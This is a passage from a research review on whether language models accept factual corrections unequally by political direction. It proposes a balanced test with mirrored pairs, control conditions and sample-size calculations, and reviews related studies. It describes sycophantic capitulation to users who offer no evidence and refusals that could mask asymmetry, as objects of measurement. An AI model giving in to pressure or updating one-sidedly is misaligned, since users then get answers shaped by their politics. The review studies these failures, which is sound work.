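| Change in log-odds | 2.20 | 0.41 |

The model should now oppose the patrols in the progressive-direction version and continue to oppose them in the mirror version. Swapping the two sources would produce the opposite pattern, although this one makes the model look as if it accepts only progressive corrections.

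Models respond to a source's reliability when the prompt states it. Shapira and colleagues told four models how often a source had been right in the past, and the models adopted its answer more often as that figure rose. The questions had no political content, so the experiment doesn't show whether models judge reliability evenly when they have to estimate it themselves.

Distrust of a source can be used to excuse many kinds of unequal updating. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) examines when apparently biased updating, including confirmation bias, is consistent with Bayesian updating by someone who does not fully trust the source. The paper adds that calling such a person rational may have consequences that further data could test. For a language model, one such consequence is that its distrust should depend on the source, not the conclusion. If it doubts a police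 department's table showing that deaths fell, it should also doubt one showing that they rose, unless it has reason to think the department errs in one direction.

### Old news and rights

A fact that a model has already taken into account should not change its conclusion again. Such a fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds zero to the log-odds. A user who mentions a long national fall in crime gives the model no new information if its training data covered that fall. If the familiar facts on some topic mostly support conservative conclusions, the model would be justified in making smaller updates in the conservative direction.

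This defence works only when the user corrects something the model's conclusion did not depend on. It fails in the policing case because the model gave a false result as its reason, so it can hardly have been relying on the true one.

Some conclusions rest on rights, so evidence about consequences may not change them. This can make a model's updating asymmetric. For example, a model's case for the patrols might be that they save lives, and its case against them that officers stop innocent people without cause. Evidence that deaths rose would remove the case for the patrols, but evidence that deaths fell would leave the case against them intact. The model would then move in the progressive direction but not the conservative one, and each response would make sense given the reason behind it.

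This defence can be checked in two ways. First, the right has to be part of the model's reasoning from the start. If the model's stated criterion was lives saved, and innocent residents appear in its reasoning only after the death count goes against its conclusion, it has changed its value premise to protect that conclusion. Second, rights also protect conservative positions, such as those on gun ownership and property, so across many topics a model that consistently gives weight to rights should sometimes resist progressive corrections for the same reason.

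### The inevitability argument

Hagendorff (2025) offers a more general defence in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that systems trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that researchers who treat this bias as a fault are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make models behave as they should.

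He starts from the common aim of making AI models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, goals he regards as closely tied to progressive ethics. Honesty means following the best evidence or expert consensus. Because denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right, an honest model will contradict that side more often. He also cites research in which training for truthfulness made models lean further left.

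Hagendorff then argues from moral psychology that liberals mainly stress harm and fairness, whereas conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers write harm and fairness into their guidelines but don't tell models to honour authority or tradition. He concludes that the lean is a predictable result of the ethical standards developers chose. He considers neutrality neither feasible nor desirable, because it would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm.

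His argument is about the baseline stance, and it gives less support to unequal updating. Honesty gives a model reason to reject false claims, whichever side makes more of them, but no reason to reject a true correction that helps conservatives. Harmlessness might affect pass-through, because a model that gives most weight to harm will respond more to a death count than to evidence about social cohesion. But both corrections in the policing case are about deaths, so a model that prioritizes preventing harm should support the patrols as readily when they save lives as it opposes them when they cause deaths.

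Moral training might still make a model reluctant to use some facts that it accepts. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a rerun of psychology experiments that varied the gender of the person being judged. The beliefs GPT-4o and Claude stated were close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own earlier answers. Yet Claude always gave a person who judged in a Bayesian way the lowest possible score for being "fair" and "just". A model like this could accept a statistic about a group but consider it wrong to act on it. If such statistics more often favour conservative conclusions, pass-through would be asymmetric for a moral reason that conservatives may not share.

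### Objections to the inevitability argument

Hagendorff's honesty argument depends on which facts people choose to check. Expert consensus on climate change and vaccines contradicts views held by part of the right. If people started instead with rent control, which many economists criticise, they might find evidence against views held by part of the left.

Selective evidence can mislead even a reasoner who handles each fact correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this point about chatbot users who are shown examples that fit their existing beliefs. A perfect Bayesian who takes such examples for a fair sample will become overconfident. The same can happen when an assistant chooses which facts to check. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a policy, five favoring the progressive conclusion and five the conservative one, each with a likelihood ratio of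 2. Together they cancel out. If an assistant checks all five progressive facts and only one conservative fact, it will multiply the odds on the progressive conclusion by 2⁵/2, or 16. Even if every fact it accepts is true, its confidence in that conclusion will rise from 50% to 94%.

The argument also depends on values that facts cannot establish. Hagendorff cites studies linking left-leaning governments to lower inequality, better health and less militarisation, and infers that their policies are preferable under ethical theories that put avoiding harm first. Someone who puts liberty or tradition first can accept all of these findings and still reject his conclusion. Two people who both want to prevent harm will also disagree about abortion if only one of them counts harm to the fetus. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such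 as whether to favour carbon taxes, rather than whether the climate is changing, because any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences in values that facts cannot settle. Hagendorff accepts that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. The lean then depends on a choice of values, which is a weaker claim than saying it is inevitable.

Experts may also lean to one side, which is not an error, since their findings may have partly shaped their political views. But suppose their lean does affect their results. Researchers who dislike the patrols might report a rise in deaths 95% of the time when deaths rose, and 30% of the time when deaths fell. Their report of a rise has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3. Their report of a fall has a ratio of 0.70/0.05, or 14, because they would rarely report a fall by mistake. If experts lean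 left in this way, a model should give more weight to their findings when those findings help conservatives. This is the reverse of the asymmetry that the argument from honesty might seem to excuse.

The premise that models lean left is open to question. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the lean may be an artefact of forced-choice questionnaires, where a model cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Hagendorff concedes that many of the studies have poor methods but thinks their number makes up for it, which is doubtful if they share the same flaw. Stray and colleagues avoided that flaw by having 7,434 Americans rate free-text answers to questions taken from Reddit. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models won more approval from the liberal side on average, so the lean does not come only from the format. Grok's answers were the exception, which counts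 against the claim that aligned models necessarily lean left, unless Hagendorff would say that Grok is not properly aligned.

### The same dispute about people

Hagendorff also cites research that describes conservatives as more rigid thinkers. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and some who disagree have now tested it together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each of three positions: that conservatives are more rigid, that the left and right are equally rigid, and that extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates.

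The researchers considered 44 measures of rigidity and agreed unanimously on only one, which was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence for it. They then surveyed 2,012 people to find matched statements, and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. One pair of statements was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Every statement had some empirical support, so on these topics at least, the evidence did not all favour one side.

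In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated one statement from each pair for accuracy from 0 to 100, read that research supported it, and rated it again. In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7; in the second, liberals raised theirs by 14.7 and conservatives by 12.8. The gaps between the groups are standardised differences of 0.11 and 0.10, although the abstract gives about 0.05. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen liberal would update more than a randomly chosen conservative about 53% of the time.

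The effects of extremism were also tiny. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more extreme updated by 1.0 to 1.5 points less, and people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative updated by 0.6 to 1.0 points less. The researchers agreed on the numbers but disagreed about how to interpret them. They expected some colleagues to read the results as support for greater rigidity on the right, and others as support for symmetry.

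The study also treated people who updated more as less rigid, without calculating how much the evidence justified updating. In the first study, that evidence could be a single sentence reporting that a named university had found the statement to be true. Someone who moved 10 points may have judged the evidence better than someone who moved 30.

Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, argues that rejecting unwelcome evidence is not proof of motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. Partisans may reject evidence because it appeals to values they don't hold, or because it conflicts with what they already know. He borrows the example of an oncologist who dismisses a news story about a herbal cure for cancer. She may not want the cure to fail, and in Bayesian terms she may be giving the story its full weight. If she starts with a 0.1%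 probability that the cure works, and the story has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the cure's favour, she should end at about 0.9%, which looks to others like a refusal to update.

To separate motive from knowledge and values, Kim ran two experiments with a total of 6,020 participants. In the first, Democrats and Republicans read evidence that the Affordable Care Act was either raising or slowing the growth of health costs, which both parties considered important. Both groups moved in the direction of the evidence, and the gap between their attitudes to the law narrowed by an average of 4 points. Attitudes also changed with beliefs about costs, unlike in the immigration surveys by Hopkins and colleagues.

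In the second experiment, Kim made randomly chosen participants more hostile by having them write about what they disliked in the other party, read a message that insulted one side, or both. Unwelcome evidence moved attitudes by 6 points in the calm condition and 3 in the hostile conditions, while welcome evidence moved them by 4 and 7. Random assignment meant that the groups had similar values and knowledge, so neither could explain the change. Reasonable distrust of insulting messages could not explain it either, because it would have weakened welcome evidence as well. Kim's simulations showed that updating closely matched that of unbiased Bayesians in the calm condition but not in the hostile ones.

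### What carries over to models

Like a person, a model may reject a correction because of its prior knowledge, its values or its distrust of the source. Kim's way of ruling out these alternative explanations also applies to models. If a model gives the same table less weight after an added insult that has no bearing on the table's reliability, neither its knowledge nor its values can explain the difference.

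The human results do not transfer to directional asymmetry in language models. Bowes and colleagues asked whether liberals or conservatives update more, averaging over evidence for both sides, whereas directional asymmetry is a difference in how much a single model updates depending on which side the evidence supports. A group could update less overall and still treat both directions alike, so even a large effect of conservatism on overall updating would not have predicted which way a left-leaning model moves more easily.

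There is also little sign that models copy human motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments. No model's pattern of responses correlated strongly with the human one. Many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few answers for any comparison. Most of the models were small or several generations old. Some of the materials, such as a warning that the participant will have to justify their party affiliation later, also make little sense for a model without a party.

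A person may defend a conclusion to protect their standing or to please those around them. Shapira and colleagues looked for something similar in models by telling them that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about equally in both cases. Training could still make models update one-sidedly without any such motive.

Unequal updating is easier to study under controlled conditions in models than in people. A person who has read that deaths rose cannot forget it before reading that they fell, so psychologists compare different people, whose values and knowledge may differ. A tester can give both versions to the same model, starting fresh each time and keeping the stated value premise, the source and the confidence in the mistaken premise the same. An asymmetry that remains under these conditions is much harder to justify.

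## How to test for the asymmetry with a balanced set of factual corrections

A fair test would correct a model's factual mistakes in both political directions, keep everything else the same, and compare how far its conclusions move. No published study appears to have done this. But researchers have built many of the necessary parts, including sets of real findings sorted by political direction and ways to measure how often a model gives in without a reason.

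### The nearest existing experiments

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models predict the results of economic research equally well when the results favour government intervention and when they favour free markets. The study started with 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from leading economics and finance journals. Four language models, which did not see the results, labelled what a supporter of each side would expect. The expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the interventionist expectation for 507 of these and the free-market expectation for 371.

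Twenty models then read about each study's setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. On average, they correctly predicted 70.3% of the findings that fit the interventionist view and 59.8% of those that fit the free-market view. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist findings. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the exceptions and did 3.3 percentage points better on the free-market findings.

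This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Of the findings that fit one side, 57.7% fit the interventionist view, and so did 59.5% of the models' comparable predictions. A forecaster who knows how often each type of result occurs will lean toward the more common type when unsure, and so will be right more often when that type is true. But such a forecaster's mistakes would fall about equally on both sides. The commercial models' mistakes were nearly balanced, with interventionist mistakes outnumbering free-market ones by 2.3% of all mistakes. The figure for the open-weight models was 7.3%, which is stronger evidence of bias.

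Lee and colleagues did not correct the models in this experiment. The closest they came was to show them one related finding before the question, but a result from a different study does not show that a model's premise is wrong. When the right answer favoured free markets, the commercial models got 66.5% right after a free-market example and 66.9% after an interventionist one, so the example's direction made almost no difference.

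*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tests how models respond to questions that contain false claims about German political parties. When a GPT model had strong knowledge of the right answer, it corrected or rejected the false claim most often for the far-right AfD (57% of cases), followed by the left-wing party Die Linke (52%). It sometimes rejected claims linked to the AfD even when its knowledge was weak. This suggests that a model can treat a claim differently because of the party involved, but the study tested false claims in the user's question, not true corrections of the model's own mistakes.

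### Choosing issues and fixing the value premise

On a suitable issue, the parties favour different conclusions, but a fact could settle the matter for anyone who accepts a stated value premise. The issues should cover several policy areas. In Lee and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap ranged from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade, so a test using only healthcare could find a large asymmetry that does not exist elsewhere.

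Some items could come from experiments on motivated reasoning in people. The four experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated with language models cover topics such as fracking, oil drilling, tax cuts and the DREAM Act, a proposed US law for young immigrants. One includes corrections of politicised claims about new technologies. These corrections raised support for the technologies in the original human study, so a balanced test would also need corrections that lower it. Most of the other materials vary arguments, party endorsements or the reader's motives instead of facts. They are also about a decade old, and models may have seen them in training.

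*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) provides 40 policy findings from 11 countries, each with a clear direction and at least one peer-reviewed study behind it. The finding that US laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime, for example, could serve as a correction in the progressive direction.

For moral questions, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) offers 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. Sauter and Schirmer changed each dilemma slightly while keeping the possible actions and main outcomes the same. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, others described the victim's suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

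These changes do not correct a fact, and the dilemmas have no party labels, but a tester could use the same method and change only the fact on which the decision depends. The results also suggest that one vivid phrase in one half of a mirrored pair could shift a model's answer as much as the asymmetry the tester hopes to measure.

The prompt should then state the value premise. In the policing case, it could specify that the city will judge the patrols only by whether they save lives, which rules out objections based on other values.

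Some items should leave the premise out, because real users seldom state their premises so clearly. Those items would show whether the model introduces new values more often when the correction favours one side. The tester should keep items in which the model ignores a stated premise. Ignoring premises in only one direction is a form of directional asymmetry, and dropping those items would hide it.

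### Writing the two versions

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment on people that can serve as a template for mirrored pairs. Participants answered factual questions with a political slant, such as whether violent crime rose under President Obama. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than a certain number, and judged whether the message was true. If Republicans found the "greater than" message more believable, the researcher counted this as politically motivated reasoning. Three of the 14 questions were politically neutral. Neutral questions are also useful for testing models, because a model may respond differently to news of a rise and news of a fall even when the topic isn't political.

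Judging whether a message is true corresponds to acceptance. A test of models would also have to ask for the conclusion.

Small details can unbalance a pair. Suppose one table shows deaths rising from 40 to 52, and the tester makes the mirror version by swapping the columns. Both tables show a change of 12 deaths, but the rise is 30% and the fall is 23%. A better pair starts at 50 deaths in both tables, with a rise to 60 in one and a fall to 40 in the other. The source, number of streets, length of the study and wording of the model's initial mistake should also match.

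### Invented findings or real ones

A tester can mirror an invented finding exactly, but the model cannot check either version. The only evidence that the table is genuine is the user's claim, so some doubt is reasonable. The amount of doubt may also reasonably differ between the two versions. If a model's training data mostly describe patrols as reducing violence, it is reasonable for the model to give less weight to a table showing a rise in violence than to one showing a fall.

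One way to deal with this is to balance surprise across issues, so that the less expected result favours progressives in half of the pairs and conservatives in the other half. Another is to keep the table the same but change which party supports the policy. For example, the prompt could describe an invented country where the main progressive party wants more patrols, and then one where the main conservative party does. If the model responds differently, it is reacting to the party labels. However, this test misses any asymmetry tied to the policies themselves.

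With real findings, a model can compare the correction with what it has learned, and the tester knows which side is right, but the findings rarely form equal pairs. Lee and colleagues matched interventionist and free-market findings by subject and difficulty, which excluded 174 of the 878 findings and left 352 on each side. The accuracy gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. The difficulty ratings came from another language model, GPT-5-mini, which might be biased itself.

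It is even harder to match corrections on how surprising they are. Three people checked whether each finding in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The findings are also prominent enough that they are probably in models' training data, so some of the corrections may add no new information.

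Testing with both real and invented findings would help locate the cause of an asymmetry. If the asymmetry appears only with real findings, the corrections on one side may be better supported. If it appears only with invented ones, the model may be accepting one side's corrections more readily when it cannot check them.

### Ratings, wording and starting points

People from both political sides should rate each correction for its strength as evidence and its relevance to the conclusion. Each person should see only one version of a pair, since someone who sees both may guess the purpose and even out the scores. The tester should also compare the two versions' ratings within each political group. If liberals give the progressive version 5 and the conservative version 3, and conservatives do the opposite, both versions average 4 and the pair looks balanced, even though the ratings differ by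 two points within each group.

Checks like this catch problems. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three annotators examined 100 pieces of evidence that researchers had altered to change their implications. Of these, 95% were relevant to the claim, but 12% failed a check that they matched their intended label. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot correctly identified 88–91% of true headlines, compared with 80–86% for the right-leaning bot, so participants who trusted the left-leaning bot more could have been responding to its accuracy.

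Half of the questions should ask whether the city should keep the patrols and half whether it should end them, because some models tend to say "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Reversing the wording may not be enough, because a model that is averse to change might resist ending existing patrols however the tester phrases the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted "no" 83–94% of the time, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which the paper interprets as an aversion to change. The patrols should therefore already exist in half of the pairs and only be proposed in the other half.

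At baseline, the model should also support the patrols in one version about as strongly as it opposes them in the other. Unequal baselines can make an asymmetry hard to interpret, as they did in Törnberg and Schimmel's identity-cue experiment. Across the 22 models that Sauter and Schirmer compared, however, the size of the shift did not depend on the baseline, so correcting for room to move would have created differences between models that the raw shifts did not show. The choice of scale matters much less when the baselines match.

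Matching can introduce its own error. Suppose a tester asks each question ten times and keeps the items on which the model supported the patrols nine times. On some of those items, the model only slightly favoured the patrols and happened to say "yes" unusually often. Its support will fall when the tester asks again, even without a correction. To avoid counting that fall as an update, the tester should choose items using one set of answers and measure the baseline with another.

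Each version needs a fresh conversation, and the order of the answer options should vary at random. Sauter and Schirmer, for example, collected 60 answers per scenario by asking about each one in three formats, with the two actions in both orders, and repeating each combination ten times.

The test should report refusals separately for each direction. If a model refuses mainly after corrections that point in a conservative direction, the remaining answers could make its updating look symmetric. Pate and colleagues excluded a model from a comparison if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, and only three of their ten models answered enough questions in all four experiments. For several models, the number of missing answers depended on the information in the prompt.

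### Three controls

A model may change its conclusion after a correction because of the evidence, because the user disagrees, or because it reacts to anything that looks like a correction. Three control messages help to separate these causes. In the progressive-direction version of the policing case, the messages could be:

| Condition | Message from the user | What a change of conclusion would suggest |
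|---|---|---|
| True correction | The table shows that deaths rose | Use of the evidence, plus any of the effects below |
| Bare disagreement | "I think you're wrong about the patrols" | Giving in without a reason |
| False correction | The user says deaths rose, but the table shows a fall | Failure to check the claim |
| Irrelevant fact | The study lasted 14 months, not 12 | A reaction to being corrected at all |

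Bare disagreement is the most important of these controls, because a count of changed answers mixes good updates with bad ones. *FIGS* (2026) gives an example from SYCON Bench, which scores whether a model holds its position over five rounds of disagreement. On scenarios designed to include justified corrections, 14 of the 25 changes of position were correct updates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses different questions to measure good and bad updates. It counts how often a model abandons a right answer when the user gives no new information, and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies relevant evidence.

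That method requires right answers, which political conclusions often lack. A tester can instead use both messages on the same item and subtract. Suppose that a model changes this many answers out of 100:

| | Progressive direction | Conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| After the true correction | 45 | 35 |
| After bare disagreement | 25 | 15 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |

Evidence adds 20 changed answers in each direction, so the model responds equally to evidence from either side. It still changes 10 more answers in 100 after progressive corrections, but this asymmetry comes entirely from the model giving in more often to progressive users who offer no evidence.

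*BASIL* uses a similar subtraction. It compares a model's estimates when nobody gives an opinion, when an unnamed third party gives one, and when the user gives the same one. The difference between the last two isolates the effect of the opinion coming from the user. A political test could do the same by having a third party, instead of the user, supply the table in some conversations.

Subtraction assumes that the effects of evidence and pressure add up, which may not be true. In the example, bare disagreement already changes 25 answers in the progressive direction, leaving 75 for the evidence to change. In the conservative direction it changes 15, leaving 85. The evidence then changes 27% of the remaining answers in the progressive direction and 24% in the conservative direction. The difference is small here, but it would grow if bare disagreement changed more answers.

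Bare disagreement can also be informative. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge with no evidence can lead a model to correct its own mistakes if it has room to reason before answering. Subtracting the effect of such a challenge would remove some reconsideration along with the capitulation. At a minimum, the model should have the same room to reason in every condition. The message should also avoid claims that experts or most people disagree, because those claims are themselves evidence, though weak. The nudges in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* did include such claims.

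The message also needs several wordings. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) used four types of pushback with five paraphrases each. In one small Llama model, an effect from an earlier version of the experiment disappeared once the researchers averaged over the paraphrases.

Even a careful subtraction separates two behaviours without separating the mechanisms inside the model that produce them. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions and other measures that made models defer less to users also made them follow reliable sources less, with a correlation of 0.87 among commercial models. When they disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

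False corrections show whether a model is discerning or just lenient. Suppose it accepts 90% of true progressive corrections and 80% of true conservative ones. If it also accepts 40% of false progressive corrections but only 10% of false conservative ones, it is checking conservative claims more carefully, and its lower acceptance of true conservative corrections would be a side effect. To write a false correction about a real finding, the tester can state a result that the model should recognise as false. If the finding is invented, the user's summary can contradict the table, as in the policing example.

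The irrelevant fact may be an important control, because a model's answers can shift after it reads unrelated material. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), models played voters from different parties and read a briefing. Gemini's answers shifted by −1.36 on the paper's measure after a briefing on the policy in question, and by −0.75 after an irrelevant one, so more than half of the effect could have come from reading any briefing. GPT-5.1 also shifted by −0.75 after the irrelevant briefing but by +0.50 after the policy one, so a comparison with no briefing would have badly understated its response to the policy content. A tester could combine this control with bare disagreement by having the user correct the study's length and add that the model is wrong about the patrols.

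### Separating acceptance from pass-through

After each correction, the tester asks the model whether deaths rose or fell and what the city should do. The first answer shows whether the model accepted the correction, and the second shows how far its conclusion moved. If the model changes its conclusion only when it accepts the correction, its average shift equals the acceptance rate multiplied by pass-through, which is the average shift when it accepts.

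Suppose that a model accepts 90% of corrections in one direction, and that its support for the corrected conclusion then rises by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other direction it accepts 80%, and its support rises by 0.20:

| | Acceptance | Pass-through | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Direction B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

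To find out how much of the 0.11 comes from each stage, multiply the gap in one by the average of the other:

- Acceptance: 0.10 × (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.025
- Pass-through: 0.10 × (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.085

These two parts always add up to the whole gap. Using the averages avoids an arbitrary choice between multiplying the acceptance gap by direction A's pass-through, which would give 0.03, and multiplying it by direction B's, which would give 0.02.

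Although the gaps in acceptance and pass-through are the same size, pass-through accounts for 77% of the difference in shifts. The model already accepts most corrections, so a difference in how much accepted corrections change its conclusions affects more cases. If better sources raised acceptance in direction B to 90%, the shift there would rise only to 0.18, still 0.09 below the shift in direction A.

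The accepted corrections may not be comparable between the two directions. If the model accepts only the most convincing 80% in direction B, its pass-through there comes from an easier set. The tester can check this by adding a condition with an instruction to assume the table is accurate. Any difference that remains cannot come from which corrections the model accepted.

Language models can fail at the pass-through stage even when no politics is involved. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) gave nine models logic problems about made-up things with names such as "Kitylu", so that the models could not rely on anything they had learned. Each problem began with general rules and a conclusion to judge. The researchers then added facts one at a time, asking after each whether the conclusion still followed and, in one type of problem, whether the new fact had strengthened it, weakened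 it or made no difference.

In these problems, models often identified a fact as evidence against a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. When new evidence defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model classified the evidence as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 85.1% and 14.9%. GPT-5.1 revised its answer correctly in 3.5% of such cases.

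Sadhu and colleagues found that models did much better when new evidence supported their current answer, and they call this confirmation bias. Inertia could also explain much of the result, because supporting evidence required no change. A model that always repeated its first answer would get all of those cases right and all of the others wrong. A mirrored pair avoids this problem because both corrections call for a change.

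Letting a model reason at length sometimes reduced the asymmetry. In its standard mode, Qwen3-32B was 67 points less accurate on opposing evidence than on supporting evidence, but only about one point less accurate when it reasoned first. GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering but still had a gap of 67 points. On a different type of problem, about how categories inherit properties, GPT-5-mini's gap was close to zero.

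The order of the questions also affected the results. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the conclusion, the share of weakening facts that Gemma-4-31B recognised fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and the share for Qwen3-32B in standard mode fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. A political test could therefore get different results depending on whether it always asked the acceptance question first or last. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would avoid this.

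The experiment also shows that accepting a fact and recognising its relevance are separate steps. A model could accept that deaths rose without treating this as evidence against the patrols. A third question, asking whether the table strengthens or weakens the case for the patrols, would show which step failed.

Pate and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between models' judgements of arguments and their opinions. In two of the experiments they repeated, participants rated arguments for and against a policy and then said whether they supported it. Across the conditions, the correlations between ratings and support were 0.79 and 0.90 for people, but 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini. Even the most consistent model, o3-mini, reached only 0.67 and 0.66. These experiments used arguments rather than facts, but they also suggest that a model's assessment of what it has read predicts its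 conclusion less well than one would expect.

### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest asymmetry that the tester wants to detect and on how much the results vary between pairs. For each pair, the tester subtracts the shift in one direction from the shift in the other. Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, which means that individual pairs typically fall about 0.4 above or below the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs:

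*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.4 / 0.05)² ≈ 500 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an asymmetry of 0.11, as in the worked example, would take about 100 pairs. Detecting one of 0.025 would take about 2,000, because halving the asymmetry quadruples the number of pairs needed.

Existing sets of items are fairly small. The study by Lee and colleagues has 352 matched findings on each side. If these were turned into corrections with the same variability, a test using them could detect an asymmetry as small as about 0.06. The 40 findings in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* could form at most 20 pairs, enough to detect only a very large asymmetry of about 0.25 or more.

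Repeating the same questions reduces the noise in a model's answers but does not remove real differences between pairs. Subtracting the effect of bare disagreement adds noise. If that effect varies as much between pairs as the effect of the correction, and the two are unrelated, the test needs twice as many pairs, or about 1,000.

Pairs on the same issue also tend to produce similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. With 25 pairs per issue and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the test requires about 1,100 pairs on 44 issues, up from the basic requirement of 500 pairs. With five pairs per issue, it requires about 600 pairs on 120 issues. Finding 120 political issues on which a single fact could reverse the conclusion may be the hardest part of the test.

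## Whether training data or preference tuning produces the asymmetry

One experiment on two models has shown directly that training a chat model on different text can change which users' political arguments it accepts. The cause of the asymmetry is much less clear, because most research on training has measured the positions models take, not how readily they change them.

### Four possible causes

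In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that comes preference tuning. Some developers also write rules on how a model should handle political questions. Each of these could cause directional asymmetry, and each predicts something different:

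| Cause | How it could work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text contains more, or better developed, progressive arguments | The base model already shows the asymmetry |
| Example answers | The examples concede progressive points and dispute conservative ones | The asymmetry appears with fine-tuning and depends on the examples |
| Preference judgements | Judges score concessions to progressive users more highly | The asymmetry appears with preference tuning and reverses if the judgements do |
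| Even-handedness rules | The model applies a rule against taking sides more strictly to one side | The asymmetry changes when developers add or remove the rule, mostly through refusals and hedging |

The causes can also combine. For example, a base model might pick up a weak preference for progressive arguments from its pretraining text, and the example answers might strengthen it.

### The Wikipedia and Grokipedia experiment

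Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether training on new text could change the left–right gap they had found in their debates. They trained one copy each of Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B on political articles from Wikipedia, and another copy of each on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. They trained each copy for a single pass over roughly 165 to 172 million tokens (words or parts of words).

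The copies then took part in the debates in which left and right users defend the same positions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model adopted the left users' arguments:

| Model | No extra training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The choice of encyclopedia made a difference of 14.4 points in the smaller model (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.9) and 8.5 points in the larger one (6.2 to 10.8). The −1.2 figure is too close to zero to count as a preference for right-wing users over left-wing users, although the smaller model became most receptive to the right, especially the radical right, in the unadjusted results.

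Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. The reduction in the larger model was 40% of the reduction after Grokipedia training. Part of the Grokipedia effect may therefore come from further training of any kind. The fairest estimate of Grokipedia's own effect is the difference between the copy trained on it and the copy trained on Wikipedia.

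The experiment shows that text added late in training can change the gap, but not that the original pretraining text created it, because Grokipedia could also have removed a gap produced by example answers or preference judgements. The articles also differ in more than politics. Human editors wrote one set and a language model wrote the other, so matching them by subject does not control for style.

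A gap near zero in the larger model could mean that it treats left and right users alike, or that it now adopts almost nobody's arguments, which would leave little room for a gap. The published gaps do not show which explanation is correct. They are also based on users' political reasoning, so they do not show how either model would respond to a corrected fact.

### Base models and tuned models

Earlier research compared base models with the chat models that developers built from them. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that base models moved left after fine-tuning, according to a summary by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a follow-up to David Rozado's 2024 work on the same question, reports that chat models often lean further left than their base versions,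 but warns that the difference could arise because base models are hard to measure. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a leftward shift in all three open-weight families it tested, with the base models close to neutral.

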